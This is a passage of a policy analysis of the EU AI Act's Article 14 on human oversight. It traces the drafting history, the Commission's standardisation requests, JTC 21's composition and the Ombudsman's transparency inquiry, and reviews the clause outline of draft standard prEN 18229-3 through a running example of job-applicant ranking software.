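*The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), which discusses the Commission's proposal, takes the stronger view that paragraphs 1 and 2 entail effective oversight, and calls this a "rather strong and non-negotiable position". The article's text supports this view well. Paragraph 1 includes the word "effectively", which would be pointless if any form of oversight were enough. The aim of oversight under paragraph 2 is to reduce risk, and oversight that never catches an error doesn't do that. Paragraph 5 goes furthest, because it requires measures to ensure that nobody acts on an unverified match.

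*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also treats effectiveness as central and the five abilities as indicators of it. Its own conditions for effective oversight include access to the relevant knowledge, the power to change the outcome, and fitting intentions. It finds the first two in Article 26 but little equivalent for the third, because the Act regulates what people do rather than what they intend. A competent recruiter with full authority who only wants to finish quickly could satisfy the legal criteria and still be a poor overseer.

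The text also supports the weaker view. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* says the article requires that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present. Systems must be designed so that people "can" oversee them, and overseers must be "enabled" to do certain things. Paragraph 2 refers to an aim, and paragraph 4 to what is appropriate and proportionate. The article addresses the provider, which finishes its design before the sale and has no control over how carefully a recruiter works a year later.

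The drafting history mostly favours this second view. "Fully understand" became "properly understand", and detecting anomalies became a purpose rather than a result. In 2021, paragraph 4 required the oversight measures to enable people to act, whereas the final text concerns how the provider supplies the system. EUR-Lex prints Parliament's amendment to paragraph 1 without the word "can", so that high-risk systems would have to be designed in such a way "that they be effectively overseen". The omission may be a slip, because the Council's table still has the word in Parliament's column. The final text includes "can".

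On balance, the second reading fits the words better, but it requires more of providers than it first appears to, because whether people can effectively oversee a system is a factual question. Suppose the ranking company runs a trial in which trained recruiters, with plenty of time and full authority, still miss most of the bad rankings. People evidently cannot oversee this product effectively, so the company has failed on either reading, even if it provides a stop button and a page of warnings.

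The two readings give different results when the recruiters do well in the trial but badly at work because their employer allows them only ten seconds per application. On the weaker reading, the provider has still complied with Article 14. The employer may have breached Article 26, if "support" includes time. But neither article requires either company to ensure that recruiters catch a particular share of the errors in daily use. No court has settled the question, because the requirements do not apply yet.

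Applicants will hardly be aware of this distinction, and one who reads that a person oversees the ranking will naturally assume that this person is likely to notice a mistake. The EDPS warns that deployers and the people affected by a system may wrongly assume that human operators will detect and deal with every anomaly. It adds that rules based on overly simple assumptions about oversight can leave the duties of providers and deployers unclear or short on detail.

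### What happened to human agency

The expert group's first requirement was "human agency and oversight", but the word "agency" does not appear in Article 14. Parliament tried to bring it back in a proposed Article 4a, which contained six general principles for all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Under the first principle, human agency and oversight, AI systems were to serve people as a tool, respect human dignity and personal autonomy, and function in a way that humans can appropriately control and oversee.

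This duty would have been fairly weak. Companies would only have had to make their "best efforts", and for high-risk systems they would have complied with the principles by meeting the Act's specific requirements, including Article 14. A provider could thus have satisfied the principle of agency through articles that hardly deal with it. The proposal might have made more difference to the technical standards, because the Commission would have had to include the principles in its standardisation requests, and the standards bodies would have had to treat them as objectives when drafting standards for high-risk AI.

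The negotiators dropped Article 4a. (The Act has had an Article 4a since July 2026, but that one is about using sensitive data to detect bias.) Parliament's definition reappears almost word for word in recital 27, which attributes it to the expert group. The recital encourages standards bodies to take the principles into account, so the committee drafting the standard on human oversight may consider agency but does not have to.

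Parts of the idea became binding law elsewhere in the Act. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. On manipulation, the Commission had proposed to ban only subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm, so Parliament achieved a good deal. The threshold remains high. A chatbot that deceives people into ruinous investments might well meet it, but a screen that steers a recruiter towards the top ten names almost certainly would not.

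Article 50 requires disclosure to people who deal directly with an AI system, who must be able to learn that they are doing so unless it is obvious. It also requires providers to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text as artificial. The first duty applies if a chatbot interviews the applicants, but not if software ranks their written applications in the background, because they never interact with it. In that case they depend on Article 26, which requires the employer to inform people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

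Article 86 applies after a decision has been made. A rejected applicant who believes the decision harmed their fundamental rights can ask the employer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is probably the most useful of these rights for someone who suspects a mistake. The applicant might learn from the explanation, for example, that the software had counted three years of parental leave as unemployment.

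But none of these provisions entitles the applicant to a fresh decision. They also give nobody the right to refuse ranking by software or to have a say in how an employer uses it, and they do not protect a recruiter whose judgement weakens through years of accepting the software's rankings. The data protection right against fully automated decisions does not apply once a recruiter takes a real part in the decision, so the applicant has to rely on the recruiter to notice the error.

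## Who wrote the standard, and under what instructions?

The Commission has twice told CEN and CENELEC, briefly, what it wants from a standard on human oversight. It adopted the first standardisation request, C(2023)3215, on 22 May 2023, while the AI Act was still under negotiation, and replaced it with C(2025)3871 on 23 June 2025. The standards bodies call these requests M/593 and M/613.

### What the Commission asked for

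The 2023 request followed the Commission's proposal for the Act. The standards were to specify the oversight measures a provider builds into a system and those it leaves to the organisation using the system. These measures had to let users understand, monitor, interpret, assess and influence how the system works. Where justified, the standards bodies were also to define measures for particular kinds of AI system.

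The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) has only two sentences in its part on human oversight. They require the standards bodies to write specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 14. JTC 21 therefore can't leave out automation bias or the double check of biometric matches, even if they are awkward to specify, but the request doesn't explain how to specify them. Elsewhere, the request refers readers to this part for special requirements on sector-specific rules, but the part contains none. The reference is probably left over from the 2023 version. JTC 21 is still free to write rules for hiring software.

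The instructions on accuracy are much more detailed than those on oversight. The standards must require providers to choose, declare, reliably measure and validate suitable accuracy metrics. The ranking company will therefore have to measure how often its software is right, but the instructions on oversight do not oblige the committee to make it measure how often recruiters notice that the software is wrong.

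The request partly fills this gap with a general rule that standards must include methods for testing and objectively verifiable criteria "where applicable". The committee decides, at least at first, whether a trial with real recruiters is "applicable" to oversight.

The Commission also wants the standards to reflect the state of the art, which it defines as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings. That does not necessarily include research still at an experimental stage. This is sensible for a document that thousands of companies may follow, but it makes the standard conservative. If one laboratory finds that recruiters catch more errors when they rate an application before seeing the AI's score, the committee does not have to include the technique. At a minimum, though, a standard must offer manufacturers a range of technical options.

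The timetable was never realistic. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024, and the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), circulated in January 2025, moved the deadline to 31 August 2025. The Commission adopted the new request less than ten weeks before that date. It gave the standards bodies two months to submit an updated work programme, so they could submit it as late as about a week before the standards were due.

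They missed the deadline. The request expires on 28 February 2027, and unless the Commission extends or replaces it, the committee has less than three months to finish the oversight standard under its current instructions.

### Why an international standard would not do

European committees often adopt standards from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, which were already writing some for AI. Adopting those would have been faster than writing new ones, but the JRC advised against relying on them, partly because they mostly protect the organisation that uses AI. It also wanted the European standards to set requirements for the AI system itself as well as for how a company is run, and to be specific enough for someone to check whether they are met.

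What human oversight should involve depends heavily on whose risk a standard addresses. An employer loses money if the ranking software puts a weak candidate at the top of the list and the firm hires them. If the software ranks a strong candidate 300th, the employer may lose almost nothing, because somebody else fills the vacancy. A company that designed its oversight around the employer's risk would have recruiters check the top of the list carefully. To protect applicants, it would also have to make recruiters check the bottom.

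In 2025 the Commission addressed the JRC's concern by allowing European standards for the Act to build on ISO or IEC texts only if those texts are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions and objectives. If a standard relies on a document with different aims, the standard's foreword and its annex on legal coverage must point out the differences.

The standards bodies also had no ready model for the work on fundamental rights. In its January draft, the Commission said this was the first time such bodies were developing detailed, verifiable specifications for identifying and reducing risks to those rights. Engineers have long experience in testing whether an emergency stop works, but much less in testing whether a recruiter can protect an applicant from discrimination.

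### How oversight got a draft of its own

JTC 21 first covered human oversight, logging and transparency in a single draft, prEN 18229-1. The grouping was natural because a recruiter who wants to find out why the software rejected someone needs both the records and an explanation of the scores. The committee sent the text to the Commission in January 2026 and then split it, making oversight a separate draft, prEN 18229-3.

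The standards bodies have not publicly explained why they split the work into three standards. One plausible reason is that a dispute over one subject would no longer hold up the other two. The Commission's request also lists logging, transparency and oversight as separate items, so three standards would satisfy it just as well as one.

The split makes some drafting problems harder. Under the request, the committee has to take account of how the Act's requirements depend on each other, but it should avoid long chains of references between standards. The committee may not claim that a clause covers a legal requirement if the clause only refers to another standard that addresses it. Suppose recruiters need a log of overridden rankings to spot a pattern of errors. If the oversight standard only refers to the logging standard for this, the ranking company will have to follow both.

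| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission adopts its first request |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
| February 2025 | Commission officials review all existing drafts |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission adopts its second request |
| 31 August 2025 | The standards bodies miss the new deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC allow AI standards to skip a second vote |
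| January 2026 | JTC 21 sends the combined draft, including oversight, to the Commission |
| Summer 2026 | The separate oversight draft goes to public enquiry |
| 7 October 2026 | Deadline for comments in Germany |

The result of the enquiry vote on the oversight draft is not public. A failed vote would not necessarily prevent the standard from being published. The draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, failed its enquiry and attracted 1,288 comments, yet CEN and CENELEC published the standard in 2026 and the Commission cited it in October. Even at 15 minutes per comment, though, a committee would need 322 hours, or about eight full working weeks, to go through that many comments.

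In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took two decisions to support JTC 21's work, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). To save time at the end of the process, an AI standard can now go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, without the formal vote.

The ordinary rules already allow a draft to skip the formal vote if it has not changed technically, so the risk lies in using the shortcut for one that has. For example, the enquiry draft might require a trial with recruiters, and the committee might make the trial optional after complaints about the cost. A formal vote would give the national bodies a chance to object to the weaker text. Without one, the Commission's assessment would be the main remaining check before citation. The shortcut does not help a draft that fails its enquiry, as the one on quality management did.

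### Who sits on the committee

It is hard to find out who the experts are, because the committee's internal platform shows no affiliation except the national standards body that appointed them. An expert appointed by the German body might work for a car maker, a university or a consultancy with undisclosed clients.

On 14 March 2025, JTC 21 launched a questionnaire about its experts' nationality, gender and the interests they represent. The European Commission reported in its reply to the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The full results are on the same closed platform.

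This figure is weaker evidence of balance than it seems. It combines four quite different groups, and a ministry official has different priorities from a trade unionist. "Independents" could include consultants who work for industry. A head count also doesn't show who has time to write the text. A large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for three years, whereas an academic may have to fit the work around teaching. The Commission holds no official statistics on this.

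Four organisations have a recognised role in European standardisation and receive EU money to take part. The amounts below are yearly averages for all their standardisation work, not only AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Role in JTC 21 | EU grants per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
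| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | Mostly monitors | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | Leads the task group on inclusiveness | €366,000 |

ETUC receives the least, €366,000 a year for all its work on European standardisation, so it cannot send a specialist to many meetings. Yet human oversight concerns workers, because the overseer is usually an employee and, in hiring, the people affected are looking for work. A union would probably ask questions that an engineer might not think of, such as whether the employer will blame a recruiter for every wrong decision to override the software.

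Besides money, the voting system is a difficulty for unions and consumer groups. The national bodies cast the votes, so a group that loses an argument in Brussels has to persuade national delegations one by one. According to the Commission, these organisations believe that fragmented participation at national level reduces their influence. They also struggle with long procedures, the governance of the standards bodies and a shortage of people who know how standardisation works.

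They do have some influence. SBS and ETUC got the task group on inclusiveness started in January 2023, and ANEC now co-chairs it. Other civil society groups, including 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit, take an active part. The Commission has repeatedly encouraged national authorities to join. It defends industry's strong presence by saying that drafting requires technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the result. Both points are true, but companies also bear the cost of strict oversight and have an interest in keeping it low.

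### The objection to private rule-making

Critics of this arrangement argue that questions of fundamental rights do not belong in a private committee. Some choices about oversight are technical, such as how quickly a stop command must take effect, but others only look technical. If the committee writes a standard that lets the ranking company count one-click approval of the whole list as human review, it has decided how much attention a rejected applicant can expect from a person.

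Under the Commission's checklist for assessing standards, a standard should avoid interpreting the law's requirements. But Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "properly understand" a system's capacities and limitations, and it is hard to see how the committee could turn this into a testable specification without deciding what "properly" means.

Two judgments of the Court of Justice have strengthened the critics' case. James Elliott Construction, decided in October 2016, began as an Irish dispute over crushed stone that damaged a building. The Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law partly because the Commission starts and supervises the process, including through "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies. If the Commission's control justifies giving private texts legal effect, the Commission can't easily disclaim responsibility for how they are produced.

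The Public.Resource.Org judgment of March 2024 annulled the Commission's refusal to release four harmonised standards to two non-profit organisations. It did not abolish copyright in standards, as the German association VDE stressed in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024). Industry lawyers quoted by Euronews (2024) still expected national bodies to lose the income from selling standards.

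The legal scholar Michael Veale told Euronews that the ruling did not solve the larger problem, because standards that involve fundamental rights would still be made "unaccountably and behind closed doors". This seems right, since an applicant who can read the finished standard for free learns what oversight the law requires, but not who argued for a stricter rule or why the committee rejected it.

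CEN and CENELEC's internal rules keep the drafting private. Working documents should not leave the organisations that take part in the work. Under the code of conduct, participants may not reveal who said what, or who the speaker works for, without consent, unless it is in the official minutes. These rules may make an engineer from a software company more willing to admit that its stop function is unreliable, but they also protect an engineer who opposes a test because the employer's product would fail it.

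### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, was preparing a report on AI standards. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the group that the Commission was "not responsible for the content" CEN and CENELEC produce and could only decide afterwards whether to endorse a standard.

In May the group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one JTC 21 working group. The Commission answered in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly, and had no documents showing the affiliations. The group had already complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July. The group wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, give access to the minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

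The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. She sent the Commission a list of questions and asked to inspect documents (Anjinho, 2025). One question was how the Commission could deny responsibility given the reference to "detailed monitoring" in the James Elliott judgment.

The Commission replied that the complaint had quoted it incompletely, and it now accepted a "central role" before, during and after the drafting. It described a good deal of supervision. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the application of the Act. CEN and CENELEC had to report to it regularly on progress and on who took part. (The Commission gave the interval as six months, though its own 2025 request says three.)

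The Commission's answer on the minutes is less convincing. It repeated that it held no such documents, but also explained that five officials in the responsible unit, and a few elsewhere, could log in to the committee's folders. The Commission may well be correct in law that being able to open a file on someone else's platform is not the same as holding it, but for the public the effect is the same as a refusal.

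The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. That is a good argument against excluding people with an interest, but not against requiring them to disclose it. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

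In a reply that the Commission attached, the standards bodies pointed to the public enquiry, which is open to anyone through the national bodies. They said they had done more to inform the public about AI than was usual for other standards, and listed a website, a LinkedIn group and the ETUC newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. The newsletter is useful for following the timetable, but it is subject to the same confidentiality, and it refers readers who want details of a draft to their national standards body.

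Anjinho was evidently not satisfied with the written answers, and on 30 April 2026 asked to meet Commission staff by mid-June (Anjinho, 2026). The aim was to find out whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and how it would handle requests for documents.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She nevertheless stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures that will be key to carrying out EU law, and made a series of suggestions.

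When the European Ombudsman announced the outcome two days later, the headline was that the Commission had been "asked to enhance transparency". The decision is milder than that, as Anjinho only encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to encourage the standards bodies to be more open. An ombudsman cannot force an institution to comply, and the inquiry did not cover the bodies that hold the minutes. The decision supported Corporate Europe Observatory's general concern but gave it no right to the names or documents it had asked for.

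The finding is defensible, since the Commission supervises JTC 21 closely and has rejected unsuitable texts, including an international standard on AI management. But supervision by officials is a poor substitute for public scrutiny when the question is how much protection people should get. The Commission checks whether a draft fits the law, and several very different levels of oversight might fit Article 14. The committee chooses among them and records its reasons only in its minutes.

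### The proposed standardisation regulation

On 6 October 2026, while the inquiry was still open, the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation, mainly to make standard-setting faster. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission wants to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four. The regulation would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission may issue common specifications as a fallback. It should also make it easier for smaller firms to take part.

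Two other changes could matter more for a field like AI. Other standards organisations could contribute, which would weaken the privileged position of CEN, CENELEC and their telecommunications counterpart ETSI. Companies could also use interim results of the drafting to support their claim that a product complies. OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026).

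Using interim results would have suited the ranking company, which could have pointed to the oversight draft while waiting for the final standard. It would also give some weight to a text the Commission had not yet assessed, so knowing who wrote that text becomes more important. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the regulation, and they could make Anjinho's suggestions binding during the negotiations. Such rules would probably come too late for the human oversight standard, which JTC 21 has to finish under the present law.

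## What does the draft standard on human oversight ask for?

The full draft of prEN 18229-3 costs at least €105.20 from DIN, the German standards body, but anyone can see its table of contents. DIN's listing, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives the title and starting page of every clause. The website of BSI, the British standards body, also has a function for reading and commenting on the draft, and BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* records four comments.

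The contents list shows which subjects the drafters cover and roughly how much space each one gets, but not how strict the clauses are. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. Under CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the companion draft on quality management, a provider "shall" set up procedures for reviewing its quality system at planned intervals, but "should" continually improve the system. The oversight draft has a clause called "Testing for automation bias", and the ranking company must run such a test only if the clause uses "shall".

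Public accounts by people who have read the enquiry text are hard to find. The closest is VDE's February 2026 overview, which describes the older draft that also covered logging and transparency. VDE expected guidance on five topics: the link with risk management, technical implementation, measures left to the deployer, biometric identification, and the instructions for use. All five fit the new contents list. Automation bias is not among them, so the clause on testing for it may be new, or VDE may have left it out.

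According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and it is not specific to any sector. The ranking company shouldn't expect rules about hiring, so its engineers will have to apply about 13 pages of general clauses to their own product.

| Clause | Part of Article 14 it seems to serve | What the titles add to the article |
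|---|---|---|
| 5.1 Objectives | Paragraphs 1 and 2 | Nothing visible |
| 5.2 Risk-management integration | Paragraphs 2 and 3 | Reaction time, overload, and systems in which nobody can intervene in real time |
| 5.3 Categories of oversight measures | Paragraph 3, and monitoring in paragraph 4 | Three types of measure |
| 5.4 Measures the deployer carries out | Paragraph 3 | Limitations on residual risk |
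| 5.5 Automation bias and human factors | Paragraph 4, awareness of automation bias | Testing |
| 5.6 Interpretation of outputs | Paragraph 4, correct interpretation | Training material |
| 5.7 Intervention functions | Paragraph 4, overriding and stopping | Separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing |
| 5.8 Remote biometric identification | Paragraph 5 | A technical block on unreviewed results, and independence of reviewers |
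| 6 Documentation | None directly; Articles 11 and 13 | Nothing visible |

The middle column is inferred from the titles. The official match is in Annex ZA on page 28, which only people with access to the draft can see. Two of the abilities in paragraph 4 have no clause of their own: understanding what the system can and cannot do, and deciding not to use it in a particular situation. The Commission asked for every element of Article 14, so the committee presumably covered them elsewhere, perhaps under training material or in the general part of clause 5.7.

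### Risk scenarios and reaction time

Clause 5.2 begins with identifying risk scenarios, a term also used in prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a public sample of that draft, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Its table of contents distinguishes hazards, risk scenarios, hazardous situations and harms.

In the ranking software, the hazard might be that the model scores career breaks badly. In the risk scenario, a parent applies after three years of leave and the software ranks the application 300th. The situation becomes hazardous when the recruiter plans to read only the first 20 applications, and the harm is that a good candidate misses out on a job. Working through this chain shows where a person could still step in. A recruiter could read some low-ranked applications, or the software could flag every application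 with a long break.

Fixing the model would be better still. The risk management draft has a clause on the "hierarchy of risk control", which in product safety usually means safer design first, protective measures second and information for users last. Article 9 of the AI Act follows much the same order. A provider that knows about the problem with career breaks should therefore prevent the mistakes it can, rather than rely on recruiters to catch them.

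The next clause deals with the "reaction timeframe", presumably the time a person has to prevent harm once something goes wrong. In that time, the designated person (the draft's term for whoever is assigned to oversee the system) must notice the problem, understand it and act. If the ranking software emails rejections as soon as it finishes scoring, the recruiter has no time to do this. Providers can often create time by adding a delay, such as holding the emails for 48 hours, which is probably easier than getting recruiters to react faster.

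Article 14 does not mention reaction time, so a provider could install a stop button that nobody could press in time and still claim to have followed the article's wording. The provider would find that button harder to defend after writing down how many seconds the overseer has to press it.

Clause 5.2.3 covers the selection and documentation of measures. It probably leaves the choice to the provider and calls for a record of it, since no general standard could specify the right measures for systems as different as a hiring tool and an X-ray scanner.

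Clause 5.2.4, "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", may be the most consequential in this part of the draft. Article 14 has no express exception for systems that act too fast for people to intervene. The clause's title leaves open two readings. It could excuse providers from real-time intervention, which would make it easy for makers of fast systems to avoid the requirement. It could also require other measures instead, such as automatic limits or more testing, as the expert group proposed in 2019.

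Much also depends on what counts as infeasible. Human intervention is feasible with the ranking software, even though it may score 400 applications in a few seconds and no recruiter can step in between two scores. The applicants suffer no harm until the employer acts on the scores, which may take days. It would be fair to call intervention infeasible for the prototype that brakes a car for pedestrians, because the decision and the possible collision are only seconds apart.

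### Too many alerts for one person

Clause 5.2.5 is called "Overload and conflict". An example with invented figures shows why overload matters. A large recruitment agency uses the ranking software, which alerts a recruiter whenever a score looks doubtful. There are 600 alerts per shift, and each takes 45 seconds to check, so checking them all takes 7.5 hours. The recruiter can concentrate on them for 6 hours, which is enough to check 480 and leaves 120 waiting. If this happens every day, the backlog will reach 600 alerts, a full shift's worth, after five days.

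Alerts don't arrive evenly, so the recruiter can fall behind even on a day when the total is manageable. At 45 seconds per alert, the recruiter can check 80 an hour. If 200 arrive in the first hour, 120 are still waiting at the end of it, and the last of them will wait another hour and a half. If the reaction timeframe for a doubtful score is one hour, the recruiter will get to that alert too late for it to be of any use.

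The employer could hire a second recruiter, which would reduce the work to less than four hours each but cost another salary. The provider could make the software less sensitive, so that it produces only 480 alerts, but then nobody would check the other 120 cases, and some of those would be real mistakes. Or the recruiter could spend 36 seconds on each alert instead of 45 and get through all 600. Most employers will end up choosing this last option, since it costs them nothing and nobody has to approve it.

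TechDispatch's *Human oversight* (2025), an EU publication on automated decisions, recommends that organisations give people enough time for review. It also lists operators' ability to do the task as one of the assumptions people make about oversight. The advice on review time concerns the organisation that employs the overseer, whereas a clause on overload in a product standard would make the provider consider overload before the sale. The ranking company can't know how many recruiters a customer will employ, but it can measure how many alerts its software produces per thousand applications and state how many alerts one person can handle.

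The clause must be short, since four more headings begin on the same page. It probably contains no formula and no maximum workload.

"Conflict" could mean that two recruiters give opposite instructions about the same candidate, that oversight competes with a recruiter's other duties, or that a recruiter has a conflict of interest, such as a bonus for filling vacancies quickly. The title of clause 5.2.6, "Review of oversight assignments", could likewise refer to reviewing who is assigned to oversight or how the provider and the deployer divide the measures between them. Either review would make sense when a customer's workload doubles.

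### Retrospective review, alerts and continuous monitoring

Clause 5.3 sorts oversight measures into three categories. Retrospective review gets the most space, up to two pages, while the other two get about a page each.

| Category | A possible measure in hiring | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | Each month a recruiter reads 20 random applications from the bottom of the list | Nothing in principle, but the job may already have gone to someone else |
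| Alert-triggered intervention | The software holds back an application in an unusual format and alerts a recruiter | Wrong scores that the software does not treat as doubtful |
| Continuous monitoring | Someone watches scores and rejections during a large recruitment drive | A single mistake in an otherwise normal pattern |

For the ranking software, combining alerts with a monthly sample seems best. Alerts can help individual applicants while the vacancy is still open, and the sample can reveal mistakes that never set off an alert. Constant monitoring would add little, because a recruiter learns almost nothing from watching a list of scores without opening the applications. It makes more sense for a machine that can injure someone at any moment.

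The expert group's three modes (human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command) describe a person's position in relation to the system, while the draft's categories describe when a person pays attention and what prompts them to. The draft's categories are more useful to engineers. The ranking company could not work out what to build from the term "on the loop", but it can design an alert by specifying what triggers it, who receives it and how that person can respond.

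The two schemes only partly match. Continuous monitoring resembles human-on-the-loop, although the expert group's definition of that term also included intervention during design. Human-in-command, the power to decide when and how to use a system, has no counterpart among the categories. This is understandable because the standard is for providers, while the employer's management makes those decisions.

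More surprisingly, human-in-the-loop has no obvious counterpart either. The lawyers' summary by In Principle calls it the most invasive mode, because the AI system only contributes to a process that a person completes. A simple example is a rule that a recruiter must confirm each rejection before it goes out. This isn't retrospective or triggered by unusual events, and it isn't quite continuous monitoring. The provider could perhaps treat every rejection as an alert, or the general part of clause 5.3 may cover approval in advance. Otherwise, the draft's categories omit the form of oversight that protects applicants most directly.

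### What the provider may leave to the employer

Article 14 lets a provider leave oversight measures to the deployer. Clause 5.4 seems to narrow this option. It covers the conditions for such measures, "limitations on residual risk" and notifications.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the measures are in place. Suppose, again with invented figures, that for every 100 strong candidates, the ranking software places five so low that no recruiter reads their applications. If employers check a monthly sample and the provider uses the results to correct the model, the number falls to two. The provider would like to report the lower figure, but some employers will skip the check after the first busy month, and their applicants will face the higher risk.

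A strict clause would require the provider to show that the risk is acceptable even if the employer does nothing, while a lenient one would let the provider rely on the employer to do a check, as long as the instructions describe it. The strict clause would change how providers design products, because they could no longer address a risk just by adding instructions to the manual.

Even a strict limit needs a number, but the risk management draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", as CEN-CENELEC put it in the scope. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, so the ranking company would have to decide for itself whether five unread strong candidates in 100 are too many. The draft's annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights may help, but it is informative, meaning that it contains no requirements.

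The part on "deployer-implemented notifications" probably concerns alerts that the employer's own systems have to deliver. The ranking software might detect a problem and send an alert to the employer's personnel system, which then has to show it to a recruiter. The alert is useless if the employer's IT department routes it to a mailbox that nobody reads. The provider can reduce this risk by specifying who must receive the alert and how quickly, and by supplying a test alert that employers can send when they install the product.

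### Automation bias and the meaning of a score

Clause 5.5 covers both awareness of automation bias and testing for it. Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, which an on-screen warning might satisfy. Testing goes well beyond the article's wording, because the provider would have to find out whether recruiters actually rely too much on the rankings.

The ranking company could run such a test as "real-world conditions testing", which the risk management draft defines as temporary testing in the place and circumstances in which people will use the system. Under the draft, this can include a usability study. The company could ask recruiters at a customer's office to assess applications, some of which have wrong scores. To separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes, it would also need other recruiters to judge the same applications without seeing any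 scores.

The two parts of clause 5.5 together take up less than a page, which leaves little room for instructions on how many people should take part or how many errors they may miss. The committee may have decided that these numbers depend too much on the product. Still, a provider could satisfy a vague requirement by testing five of its own employees on mistakes that are easy to spot.

The clause's heading also mentions human factors, which normally include fatigue, workload and screen design. None of these has its own clause title, though overload appears in clause 5.2.

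Clause 5.6 covers help with interpreting the output, and then training material. In the ranking software, this help might be a note next to each score explaining what the number means. It might also show which parts of an application raised or lowered the score. Recruiters could then see that a three-year gap had lowered someone's score by 15 points and decide whether that was fair.

The training material goes beyond Article 14, which does not expressly require the provider to supply any. It is not entirely new to the Act, though, because Article 9 already lists training for deployers, where appropriate, among the provider's measures for managing risk. The provider is better placed than the employer to prepare the material because it knows which job applications its model gets wrong. Good material would include real examples of bad rankings. A provider might prefer to supply a promotional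 video, and without the text of the clause one can't tell whether that would be enough.

### Disregard, override, reverse and stop

Article 14 lists disregarding, overriding and reversing an output in a single line without explaining how they differ. Clause 5.7 gives each its own heading, so a provider will probably have to consider each one separately.

A recruiter disregards the ranking by reading the applications in alphabetical order instead. This requires only that the software let people work without the ranking, though some products make that difficult, for example by showing ten candidates at a time in order of score. Overriding means replacing the software's result with one's own, for instance by moving the candidate in 300th place to the shortlist. The software must then keep that change when it next updates the list.

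Reversing an output is the hardest of the three, because the output has already had an effect. The recruiter can't unsend a rejection email, but can reopen the application and tell the candidate, if the software has kept the documents and the vacancy still exists. A provider that takes this function seriously will probably make the software wait before sending rejections. The clause could therefore affect the design of the whole product.

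The fourth heading is "Safe state transition". The word "transition" is helpful because the danger often arises while a system is stopping. If a recruiter stops the ranking halfway, some rejection emails may already be in the queue, and the system would not be in a safe state if they still went out. The safest response is probably to hold them all and mark the list as incomplete.

Together, the four functions take up less than two pages. They are the part of the draft that looks most like a traditional engineering standard, and an outsider could check much of what they require by trying out the product.

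### Two independent reviewers

Clause 5.8 applies only to remote biometric identification, so the ranking company can skip it. But it does apply when a football club uses face recognition to find banned supporters. The club's supplier will have to deal with five clauses, which add more to the law than most of the others appear to.

The first is "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". Judging by the title, under the draft the product itself should hold back a result until two people have checked it, as Article 14(5) requires. A rule in the manual would be a weak way to enforce that check. At the stadium, the steward's screen would stay blank until both reviewers had entered their answers.

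The draft also has a clause on "manual reviewer independence mechanisms". The Act doesn't specify how separate the two checks must be, and the draft evidently addresses this in some form. The simplest mechanism would be to hide the first reviewer's answer until the second reviewer has decided. A stronger one would also mix in some pairs of photographs known not to match, which would soon reveal reviewers who approve everything.

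The remaining clauses cover the review process and its interface, documentation, and the reviewers' competency. Competency fits badly with the Commission's checklist for product standards, but Article 14(5) requires competent reviewers, so the committee could hardly leave it out.

The titles do not mention the exemption for police and border authorities. If suppliers to these authorities can switch off the technical block, someone will have to make sure that other users, such as football clubs, can't switch it off too.

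### Instructions, logs and the companion drafts

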